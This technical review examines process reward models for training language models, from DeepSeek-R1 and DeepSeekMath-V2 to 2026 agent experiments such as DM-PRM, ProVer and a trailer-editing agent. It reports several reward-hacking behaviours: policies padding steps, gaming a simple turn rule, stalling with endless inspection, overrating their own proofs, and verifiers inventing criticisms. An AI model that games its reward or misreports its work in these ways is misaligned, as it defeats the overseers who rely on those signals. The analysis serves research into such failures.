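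R1's training did include two learned reward models for general requests, where no program can check the answer. One scored helpfulness and the other scored safety. The researchers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, partly to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but the safety model scored the reasoning as well. Another reward was the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. It made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. R1's training therefore rewarded some properties of the reasoning text, but not the mathematical correctness of each step.

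### Three objections to PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning PRMs:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labeling doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training process.

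*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) records that the original report gave these reasons in its main text. The revised version moves them to the supplementary material. The work also appeared in *Nature* in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

DeepSeek reports no measurements from the failed attempts, such as accuracy with and without step scores, and doesn't identify the PRM, the policy or the labels. The researchers grant that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding search, but conclude that in large-scale reinforcement learning the advantages were limited compared with the extra computation. They add that their failure doesn't mean the approach can't work.

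The researchers tried PRMs early in the project, when they also tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. If they tested PRMs on those models, the poor results may have been mostly due to the small size of the models rather than to the PRMs.

R1-Zero's solutions show how hard it is to define a step. In one, the model squares both sides of an equation twice, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and goes back to check its work. If the model corrects a mistake this way, a scorer has to decide whether to penalize the original mistake. DeepMind's 2022 rule counts everything after the first major mistake as wrong, so it would also penalize the correction.

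Some methods avoid fixed step boundaries. ASPRM, by Liu and colleagues, uses the model's confidence to decide where to split a solution, and PRIME scores individual tokens. A progress reward handles corrected mistakes fairly well, because a mistake lowers the reward only slightly if the prover usually recovers from it.

Other evidence also supports DeepSeek's concern about judging steps. *PRMBench* (2025) tested PRMs on 6,216 examples with 83,456 step labels and found them only partly able to detect different kinds of error. Human labels can be unreliable too. *DeepSeekMath* cites an estimate, from an online discussion of the PRM800K dataset, that about 20% of the dataset's annotations are wrong.

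Automatic labeling also takes a lot of compute when the reasoning is long. On competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem. If a solution of that length has 100 steps, labeling each step with eight rollouts takes 800 rollouts. Each rollout would generate about half a solution on average, so labeling one solution would take about 3.5 million tokens. OmegaPRM's binary search would reduce the 800 rollouts to 56, but it can place the error at the wrong step.

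The best response to the cost of labeling steps is to do without the labels. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025) describes methods that spread an outcome reward model's score across the steps, as PRIME does. However, the resulting scores don't directly measure whether a step is correct.

The word "inevitably" in the objection about reward hacking is too strong. Two policies trained with uPRM completed all 532 updates without visible hacking, and PURE's mixed reward was stable for 500 updates. But R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates, about 20 times as many, so these runs can't rule out reward hacking at DeepSeek's scale. R1-Zero produced 512 solutions per update, or about 5.3 million in total, and a PRM would have had to score every one.

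PRIME shows that retraining a PRM can take fairly little work when it reuses the outcome checks. Using several PRMs at once may help less. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), a PRM's reward kept rising after the policy's success rate began to fall. The researchers then trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping that some of their scores would fall with the success rate, but all the scores kept rising.

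### Why the 2024 and 2025 results can both be right

*DeepSeekMath* found that a PRM beat a learned ORM, while *DeepSeek-R1* rejected both in favor of an outcome check. Gao and colleagues found that a learned ORM adds nothing when such a check is available, so the *DeepSeekMath* result doesn't show that a PRM can improve on the check.

Training conditions had also changed in ways that make hacking easier. *DeepSeekMath* limited solutions to 1,024 tokens, whereas R1-Zero could write 32,768 and later 65,536. The weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model fell from 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* to 0.001 for R1-Zero, and DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. A policy that can write longer solutions and change more during training has more opportunities to find a PRM's errors. This explanation is plausible, but DeepSeek hasn't published an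 experiment that tests it.

### A verifier for whole proofs

Checking only the final answer rewards correct answers reached by wrong reasoning. It also can't be used for many theorem-proving problems, which have no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues note that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted flawed ones as valid. They therefore trained a verifier that could judge a proof without a reference solution.

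They collected 17,503 problems from an online mathematics community, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier writes an analysis before giving its score. Its instructions ask it to go through the key steps, and any steps it doubted, and explain whether each is correct. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

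R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

R_format is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. A correctly formatted response that gives a score of 0.5 to a proof that deserves 0 earns a reward of 0.5.

This verifier examines the steps of a proof, but the policy receives only one score for the whole proof, so it isn't a PRM in the usual sense. One gap still counts against every step of a long proof. Unlike an ordinary outcome reward, which checks only the final answer, the score depends on whether the steps are sound. OpenAI's small-scale experiment in 2023 used a similar label, which counted a solution as correct only if every step passed.

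Giving the whole proof a single score answers some of the objections to process rewards in *DeepSeek-R1*. Nobody has to define a step, and splitting the proof into more steps can't add to the reward. But the verifier is still a learned model that a policy might exploit, and DeepSeek now accepted the extra work of retraining it.

### Checking the verifier's criticisms

The researchers noticed a weakness in the reward above. If a proof deserves a score of 0, the verifier can earn full reward by giving it 0 for an invented reason. The score would be right, but the criticism wouldn't help anyone repair the proof.

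Their solution is *meta-verification*, in which a second model checks whether the problems the verifier reports really exist and whether they justify its score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict these ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

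R_score is the earlier term 1 − |s′ − s|. An analysis that gives the correct score but includes an invented criticism now gets no reward if the meta-verifier rates it 0.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. However, the meta-verifier produced these quality ratings, and training had rewarded the verifier for earning high ones. Some of the increase may therefore come from analyses that the meta-verifier overrates. New expert ratings would be a stronger test.

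### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The researchers next trained a proof generator, using the verifier's score as its reward. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z, the reward for the self-assessment, is R_score × R_meta. R_score measures how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the written assessment.

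The table shows the reward for several cases, assuming that the format is correct and that the meta-verifier gives an accurate assessment the full rating of 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A failed proof scores 0.24 instead of 0 if the generator admits the failure, but a better proof scores much higher. This encourages the generator to find and fix flaws before it finishes. The researchers also put the scoring rules in the generator's prompt so that it could deliberately work towards the reward.

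The reward doesn't train the generator to express uncertainty, though. Suppose the generator estimates that its proof has probability p of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. Leaving aside the meta-verifier's rating, a self-score of 1 earns 0.24p on average, a self-score of 0 earns 0.24(1 − p), and a self-score of 0.5 always earns 0.12. If p is even slightly above one half, a self-score of 1 earns the most on average.

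The reward also measures agreement with the verifier rather than honesty itself. If the verifier misses an error, the generator gets less reward for pointing it out than for claiming the proof is perfect.

### New labels from repeated checks

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new examples to keep up. At first, people labeled new proofs with the help of several analyses from the verifier. The researchers later automated the process:

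1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes m assessments, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that appeared, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a confirmed problem, the label is 1.
5. In the remaining cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

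Unlike ScalePRM's majority vote, this procedure lets a minority of the checks decide. If each of 16 independent analyses has a 30% chance of finding a real error, a majority vote will almost always miss it, but at least two analyses will find it 97% of the time, provided the meta-verifier recognizes the error.

Letting a minority decide would also reject many sound proofs without a filter for false criticisms. If each analysis has a 10% chance of reporting a false flaw in a sound proof, at least two of 16 will report one for 49% of sound proofs. If the meta-verifier confirms only one in ten of these false flaws, the figure falls to about 1%. These rates are hypothetical, and the real benefit is probably smaller because repeated checks by one model tend to share their errors.

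Automatic labels completely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. The researchers say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no rate of agreement. However, Yang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators can adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stagnates or declines. The most informative results are therefore those graded by human experts or against outside standards.

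### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the final model began with 64 proofs per problem and wrote 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 in total, before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs using the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proofs.

| Competition | Problems solved | Share of points |
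|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, plus partial credit on one | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, plus one with minor errors | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90. The proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks. For the other problems, the generator usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. This suggests that the verifier's judgments were accurate as well as consistent, at least on these 24 problems.

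DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas on 91 problems of Chinese high-school competition level, without revising its proofs. But DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and the model had been trained to satisfy earlier versions of that verifier. Human experts graded the proofs for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems. There, the model did better than Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the basic half and remained competitive on the advanced half.

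The experiments show that a policy trained on a learned judgment of its reasoning can reach these competition scores, but they don't establish how much of the improvement came from that judgment. The researchers didn't train a comparison model using only final answers, and the scores also reflect a strong base model and a very large search.

A proof can also be checked without a learned verifier if the policy writes it in a formal language such as Lean. A program can then confirm every step, which makes an outcome check possible. Seed-Prover, a system for formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad. Formal proof guarantees correctness, but DeepSeek's verifier can judge ordinary mathematical writing without first translating it.

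### What laboratories disclose

DeepSeek has revealed more about how it designs process rewards than about how much they help. Of the three papers, *DeepSeekMath-V2* discloses the most about its method, including the scoring rules, prompts and reward weights, and DeepSeek released the model. But the paper omits the values of n, m and k used in the labeling loop.

Other laboratories' disclosures are also incomplete. Neither the Qwen team's study of its PRMs nor OpenAI's 2026 guidelines on graders shows whether the company behind it used step rewards to train its main models.

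Little evidence from large training runs has been published, and researchers sometimes draw conclusions from R1's success that it can't support. R1's reasoning reward used neither an ORM nor a PRM, because DeepSeek considered both vulnerable to hacking. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* nevertheless calls R1 an ORM-based method and takes its success as evidence that PRMs are easier to exploit than ORMs. A survey by Zheng and colleagues similarly rates ORMs as the most resistant to hacking because they rely on known answers. But a learned ORM uses known answers only as training labels, and a policy can still exploit its mistakes during reinforcement learning. R1's results support the outcome check, which compares each new answer with the known one.

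## Step rewards for agents that use tools: experiments of 2026

For an agent, the natural step is a turn: one response from the policy plus whatever the environment returns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes methods that treat each turn as a single action. Three experiments from late 2026 added turn-level rewards to outcome rewards. Two raised success rates on household, shopping and search tasks. In the third, on video editing, a constant process reward made the agent worse at three of four tasks than training on outcomes alone. This problem went away when the researchers phased the reward out partway through training.

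### What changes when a step is a turn

The environment runs each action separately, so nobody has to decide where a step ends. A policy can't merge its whole solution into one step by leaving out blank lines, as PURE's policies did, but it can still take unnecessary turns.

A program can also inspect what a turn did. *WorkRover* (2026) runs fixed checks on the recorded state of the environment before and after each turn, and credits at least half of any improvement to the turn that produced it. An earlier turn can share the credit if, for example, it read a table that the later turn used. Without this sharing, turns that only gather information get no credit, because they don't change the state. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) argues that, because state checks miss these turns, the default should be equal credit for every turn when a program checks only the final state and neither exact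 labels nor a learned judge is available.

Episodes are also long. *TRACE* (2026) points out that outcome rewards work well for short reasoning but become sparse and noisy over tens or hundreds of tool calls. With GRPO, a failure after 50 turns counts equally against every turn.

Much as progress rewards do in mathematics, *TCPO* (2026) distinguishes the quality of a turn's output from the turn's contribution.

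### One yes-or-no question per turn

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, score turns with a *decision model*, a general model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. In their method, DM-PRM, they give the model the task and a log of the episode, and ask whether each turn made progress towards completing the task. They didn't train the model or give it any step labels.

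The probability p becomes a step credit c, which DM-PRM adds to the usual advantage with a weight w:

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all turns in the group of attempts at the same task. Each turn gets credit only for its own score.

The researchers tested DM-PRM on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with up to 50 turns, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site with up to 15. In the first round of ALFWorld training, every attempt failed in 9 of the 16 groups, but the decision model still gave different scores to turns in those attempts. Across the whole round, the average score was 0.37 for picking up an object, 0.06 for an action with no effect, and 0.15 overall. If σ were 0.2, the credits for those two actions would be +1.10 and −0.45.

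On WebShop, the same formula discouraged purchases. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored only 0.08 on average, while searches scored 0.46. Comparing all turns with each other therefore taught the agent to browse instead of buy. In a pilot run, the number of episodes with a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three rounds. The researchers fixed this by comparing each turn only with turns of the same kind, such as one purchase with other purchases, so that the credit favors better purchases without discouraging purchases in general. They also reduced w from 1 to 0.3.

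### How much the answers helped

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of tasks it completed in one attempt. GiGPO and GraphGPO are versions of GRPO that already give each turn its own credit, by comparing what happened after different attempts passed through the same state.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.6 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
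| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

On ALFWorld, adding DM-PRM to GRPO raised the success rate by 23.7 points in familiar rooms and 29.2 points in new rooms, with gains in all three training runs. On WebShop, it raised the success rate by 13.1 points. An earlier paper reported PPO success rates of 54.4% in familiar rooms and 51.5% on WebShop. HGPO, another published method, was reported to reach 92.8% in familiar rooms, 90.2% in new rooms and 71.5% on WebShop. Its result in familiar rooms was slightly higher than that of GRPO with DM-PRM.

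DM-PRM's gains were much smaller over methods that already had turn-level credit. On WebShop, it added 3.5 points to GiGPO and 2.1 to GraphGPO, less than the spread between runs of those methods. It also lowered GiGPO's success on tasks with two objects, from 81.1 to 67.8 in familiar rooms.

The WebShop gain over GRPO also comes partly from goals the model saw in training, because the standard software shuffles goals in a way that puts most test goals into the training set. When Fan and colleagues kept the test goals out of training, DM-PRM scored 77.0 and GRPO 69.2, a gap of 7.8 points.

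A simple rule could not replace the decision model. The researchers tried giving a score of 1 to each turn that was valid, had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier turn with the same result, and 0 to every other turn. The policy learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds, its success rate in validation was 11.7%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO and 71.1% for DM-PRM.

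Scoring added about ten seconds to each ALFWorld round and cost less than $20 per run. Because the agent learned to finish sooner, a run took over a third fewer environment steps than a GRPO run and less time overall.

The decision model, Jev 1.13, is harder to assess because its provider doesn't disclose the underlying language model or how it was adapted (*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, 2026). *General Decision Models* (2026) found that Jev does best on local decisions with explicit evidence and is weaker when a decision depends on background knowledge or well-calibrated uncertainty. ALFWorld suits it well because the log records what each action did. A task where judging a turn's value requires expert knowledge would be a harder test.

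### Checking a judge's guess with rollouts

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProVer, which has a judge model identify the turns that decided an episode, then measures whether those turns mattered instead of using the model's opinion as a reward.

Suppose the task is to put a clean knife in a drawer, and two of eight attempts succeed. The version of GRPO used here subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so every turn in a successful attempt starts with an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. ProVer then works as follows, with invented numbers:

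1. It takes the shorter of the two successful attempts.
2. The judge, a language model with tools for searching the failed attempts, finds that most of them put the knife away unwashed. It proposes turns 7 and 8 of the successful attempt, in which the agent went to the sink and washed the knife.
3. The software restores the environment to its state before turn 7, and the current policy finishes the task eight times. Two rollouts succeed.
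4. It restores the state after turn 8 and runs eight more. This time six succeed.
5. The difference, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, becomes a bonus for turns 7 and 8, raising their advantage to 1.25. The other turns keep 0.75, including one in which the agent opened an empty cupboard.

If the difference is zero or negative, no turn gets a bonus, so a bad proposal wastes rollouts but usually does little damage. The judge can propose up to four consecutive turns, excluding the last turn of the episode.

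Eight rollouts give a noisy estimate, and keeping only positive differences biases it upwards. If the policy succeeds half the time both before and after a useless pair of turns, the difference is positive by chance about 40% of the time. The average bonus, counting cases with no bonus as zero, is about 0.10. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The bias is small compared with a real effect of 0.5, but it could obscure the effect of a turn that helps only slightly.

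### ProVer's gains and their cost

The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld and WebShop, and on SearchQA, where the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. CriticSearch, one of the comparison methods, used the same judging model but assigned credit directly from its judgments of individual actions.

| Training | ALFWorld, 2B | WebShop, 2B | SearchQA, 2B | ALFWorld, 4B | WebShop, 4B | SearchQA, 4B |
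|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.1 | 42.5 | 35.6 | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 |
| GRPO with extra rollouts | 84.1 | 39.0 | 37.8 | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 |
| GiGPO | 85.8 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 97.0 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| CriticSearch | 85.1 | 39.2 | 38.5 | 95.3 | 48.1 | 43.5 |
| ProVer | 90.8 | 47.7 | 39.8 | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 |

ProVer improved on GRPO in all six cases, by an average of 5.4 points for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger. The abstract reports these as relative gains of 9.91% and 7.12%. GRPO did not improve on average when given as many extra rollouts as ProVer used, so additional sampling alone doesn't explain the result.

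The choice of turns also mattered. When the researchers picked turns at random but kept the same rollout test, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.7, slightly below plain GRPO's 60.1. When the judge picked them, the model averaged 64.4. With a larger judge from the same family, it averaged 62.4. The lower score may reflect a difference between the judges or just variation between training runs. The researchers repeated only the evaluations, three times each, so the paper doesn't show how much training runs vary.

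With ProVer, the 4-billion-parameter policy generated 2.4% more tokens on ALFWorld, 11.6% more on WebShop and 16.8% more on SearchQA. The increase is small because ProVer tests only one segment per group, and only in groups where one to three of the eight attempts succeed. The judge cost between 4 and 11 cents per update, or roughly $4 to $11 for a run of 100 updates. The time per update rose more on SearchQA, from 1.39 to 2.25 minutes, than on ALFWorld, where it rose from 3.39 to 3.73.

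ProVer also needs an environment that can be reset to an exact earlier state. A simulated kitchen allows this, but an agent that has sent an email or paid for something on a real website can't go back and try the next turn eight times.

### An editing agent that kept looking

The agent in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* edits movie trailers. Depending on the task, it chooses, orders or trims shots, or adds sound and transitions. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films.

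Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each turn −1, 0 or +1. The training method averaged three ratings per turn, normalized that average against those for the same turn number in other attempts at the task, and added the result to the outcome advantage with a weight of 0.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the finished edits where a program couldn't do so alone.

With the weight fixed at 0.5, process rewards rose after update 30 while outcomes worsened. The trained agent averaged 82 turns per task, compared with 45 after outcome-only training, and made three times as many tool calls. It ran out of budget in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% after outcome-only training. An attempt without a valid finished edit scored zero, even if the agent had inspected the footage carefully.

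The rating rules may have encouraged this. A turn could earn +1 for uncovering new, relevant information, while routine file operations earned 0 and writing a valid answer file didn't earn credit by itself. Another look at the footage could therefore score higher than submitting the result. The repetition penalty applied only when the agent ran the same command and got the same output three turns in a row. Most of the agent's extra turns may have been reasonable when judged one at a time, unlike the empty steps that policies had used to pad their solutions in mathematics.

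To phase out the process reward, the researchers set its weight at update u, between 20 and 30, to

λ = 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20) / 10]³

This falls quickly, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. From update 30 onwards, the agent trained on the outcome alone.

| Task | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed process weight | Decaying process weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
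| ordering shots | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.552 |
| trimming shots | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| sound and transitions | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| all 81 tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

With a fixed weight, the agent scored 0.482 at choosing shots, compared with 0.478 for selecting every available shot. The decaying weight recovered most of the loss and reduced unfinished attempts to 6.2%, but it beat outcome-only training on only two of the four tasks. Nearly all of its overall lead came from sound and transitions.

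That was also the longest task, averaging 65 turns after outcome-only training, compared with 32 to 38 for the others. In the untrained agent's attempts at it, the judge rated 17% of turns positive and 36% negative. This mixture was much more even than on the other tasks, where positive turns far outnumbered negative ones. Giving every turn the same credit is least accurate when good and bad turns are mixed, which may explain why process rewards helped most on this task.

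However, the sound and transitions task was the only one whose outcome score came entirely from a language model. The outcome grader and the process judge are different models from Google's Gemini family, and they may favor the same kinds of edits. The agent could have learned early in training to produce edits that such models score highly. On the two tasks graded by a program, the decaying weight scored 0.017 lower for choosing shots and 0.052 higher for ordering them. Human ratings of the finished edits would help show whether the edits improved or only matched the models' preferences.

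The researchers also chose the decay period after seeing when the fixed-weight run began to fail. Choosing it for a new task might first require a failed run on that task, or a rule for detecting when process and outcome rewards start to diverge.

### What ties each turn's score to success

ProVer's bonus is tied most directly to success, because it is the measured change in how often the current policy completes the task, using rollouts that change as the policy does. A policy can't earn the bonus just by writing turns that the judge scores highly, although it can still benefit from chance.

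DM-PRM's connection is weaker, since no one checks whether a turn that the decision model scores highly helped. The last line of the log does show whether the episode succeeded. This had little influence on ALFWorld scores, where the kind of action explained 39% of the variation and the outcome only 7%. On WebShop, however, the instructions tell the model to treat the product as the right one if the purchase succeeded. In two attempts at the same task, opening the product and buying it scored above 0.9 in the successful attempt and below 0.1 in the failed one. Some of the WebShop credit is therefore the outcome reward, redistributed to particular turns.

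The video judge's scores had no such connection. The judge was given neither the reference edit nor the final grade, so only the separate outcome reward discouraged the agent from inspecting endlessly, and with a fixed weight it wasn't enough to prevent this.

This may not fully explain why DM-PRM lasted 150 rounds on ALFWorld with a constant weight. ALFWorld ends an episode automatically when the task is complete, so the agent never has to decide to stop. A shopping agent has to make a purchase and a video-editing agent has to submit a file, and in both settings turn scores were initially higher for more searching than for finishing. Comparing purchases only with other purchases solved this on WebShop. The video researchers didn't try a similar comparison.

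How a method ties its scores to success also affects what it can learn from failure. ProVer needs at least one successful attempt in a group, while DM-PRM can score turns even when every attempt has failed. This is useful early in training, but wrong judgments are hardest to detect when no attempt has succeeded.

The largest policy in these experiments had 9 billion parameters, and the gains may shrink for stronger policies. In new ALFWorld rooms, GRPO alone reached 63.7% with the policy used for DM-PRM and 93.8% with the larger of ProVer's two policies, so the latter had only about six points left to gain. The setups differ too much to rank the methods by their improvements. All the results come from the groups that proposed or tuned the methods. An independent rerun of PURE with a different PRM collapsed, so similar reruns would be valuable here, particularly with another decision model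 in place of Jev and more than one training seed for the video agent.
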